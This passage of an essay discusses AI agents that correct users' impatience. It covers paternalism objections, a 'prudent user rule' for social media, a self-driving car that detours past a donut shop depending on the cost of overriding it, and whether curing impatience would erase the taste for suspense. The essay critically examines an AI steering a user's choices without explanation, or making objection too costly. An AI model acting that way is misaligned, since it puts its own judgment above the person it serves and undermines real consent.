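People often object that an agent that corrects impatience treats adults like children. It puts a designer's idea of a good life ahead of what the person wants, and the designer may be mistaken or have something to sell. The objection is strongest when the agent applies one standard to everyone. Benthall and Shekman describe such a standard for US trustees, who generally must invest according to modern portfolio theory. A trustee doesn't have to sell shares in a company just because a beneficiary dislikes its politics.

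Benthall and Shekman imagine a similar "prudent user rule" for social media, under which a court could find a company negligent for treating engagement as a sign of users' best interests despite research on addiction and well-being. A general rule like this would protect people who don't know they need protection, but Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that it may ignore real differences between users. Someone who loves scrolling and has no regrets would get the same treatment as someone who wants to stop.

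One reply is that the agent can't avoid taking sides. A feed has to put something at the top, and choosing it by clicks already favours the user's present self. But that doesn't justify every correction. Most people would object much more to a system that locks the kitchen than to one that offers chips, though both influence what people eat.

Many people ask in advance for help resisting their impatience. Someone who gives a friend their cigarettes hasn't lost their freedom when the friend hesitates to return them. It is harder to decide how the friend should respond when the person sincerely asks for them back, because the person may be giving in to temptation or may have changed their mind for a good reason.

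Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, propose that the agent should never rule out an option for the person. They imagine someone who wants to eat healthily and asks an AI to drive them to a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a donut shop. At every step the AI proposes an action, and the person either accepts it or overrides it, which takes some effort.

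In the earlier lunch example, Alice initially values the direct route to the cafe at 2.25 and the detour at 1.80, so she will accept the detour if the disutility of overriding the car exceeds 0.45. At the door of the donut shop, a donut is worth 10 to her and the cafe 9, so she will override the car unless the disutility of doing so exceeds 1.

| Cost of overriding | What the car can do |
|---|---|
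| Below 0.45 | Alice rejects the detour and stops for a donut |
| Between 0.45 and 1 | Alice accepts the detour and reaches the cafe |
| Above 1 | The car drives straight past the donut shop |

Çelikok and colleagues found the same three outcomes in a simulation where the AI didn't know how impatient the person was or how much they minded overriding it. When the person minded moderately, the AI first tried the direct route and the person overrode it. The AI then worked out what had happened and took the detour on later trips. In a different task, where the person understood the world better than the AI did, the AI learned from the overrides to behave better.

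Keeping every option open does not fully answer the charge, because whoever sets the cost of overriding largely determines the outcome. When that cost is above 1, Alice lets the car pass the donut shop because objecting is too much trouble. That is hard to call consent, even though the car never refused her anything. The detour is easier to defend, since she accepts it when she isn't tempted and it takes her where she asked to go. But Alice is naive, so she doesn't know why the car is taking it. If the car explained, she might say that she can resist a donut and ask for the direct route. Beth, who is sophisticated, would have asked for the detour herself.

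An honest assistant can easily help Beth. It can tell Alice that she stopped for a donut on her last three trips, and let her decide. If she still chooses the direct route, she will probably stop for a donut again despite wanting to eat healthily, and respecting her choice means accepting that.

A short wait can sometimes serve both selves without anyone having to judge which is wiser. If the person in the payment example had to give a day's notice to get the 16, it would arrive on Wednesday, when the 30 is also due, and the temptation would disappear. But someone who needed the 16 for rent due on Tuesday couldn't pay it, so a delay is better suited to decisions where waiting does little harm, such as whether to have a donut or delete an email, than to emergencies.

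### What would happen to suspense?

Correcting impatience could have a stranger drawback. In the earlier puzzle-book example, a hyperbolic reader knew that she would peek at the answers, so she chose the paced edition, which has none. If an assistant held the answers until she had finished, she would no longer need that edition and would get 18 from the ordinary book instead of 16 from the paced one. The same would happen if the assistant could somehow turn her into an exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9.

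If Looks is right about why people like experiences that hold something back, an agent that completely cured their impatience would also remove that reason to value suspense. Readers might still enjoy stories, but a writer's skill at withholding the ending would matter less to someone who was never tempted to skip ahead to it.

How much people would lose if an agent cured their impatience depends on why they enjoy suspense. On Ainslie's account, they could lose a lot, because someone without hyperbolic discounting could save a daydream until their appetite for it had grown. They would then have less need for novelists, and perhaps for other people. On Schmidhuber's account, much less would change, because even a patient reader learns nothing from a story they already know. And if people go through pleasures too fast only because they don't realize that breaks help, as Galak and colleagues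 think, curing their impatience wouldn't slow them down.

People value stories as more than aids to self-control. A reader may have started to love detective novels because they paced her, and by now love them for themselves, as Sotala thinks people come to love many things that once merely rewarded them. Such a reader has good reason to object to a treatment for impatience that would end her taste for suspense, even if she would then get 18 instead of 16, no longer need the pacing, and have no regrets.

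Her present and future selves would then disagree about what is worth having as well as when to take a reward, and extra patience doesn't settle the disagreement about what is worth having. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* would let her values change through her own exploration and reflection, but that doesn't entitle an assistant to change them for her. I think the assistant should be just as cautious even if the change would raise her total reward, because she would also be giving up her current measure of reward.

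Withholding the answers at her request is much less drastic. She is still tempted to read the last page, can ask for it back, and can go on loving detective novels. The assistant can make her wait for the ending, but someone still has to write one she won't guess.
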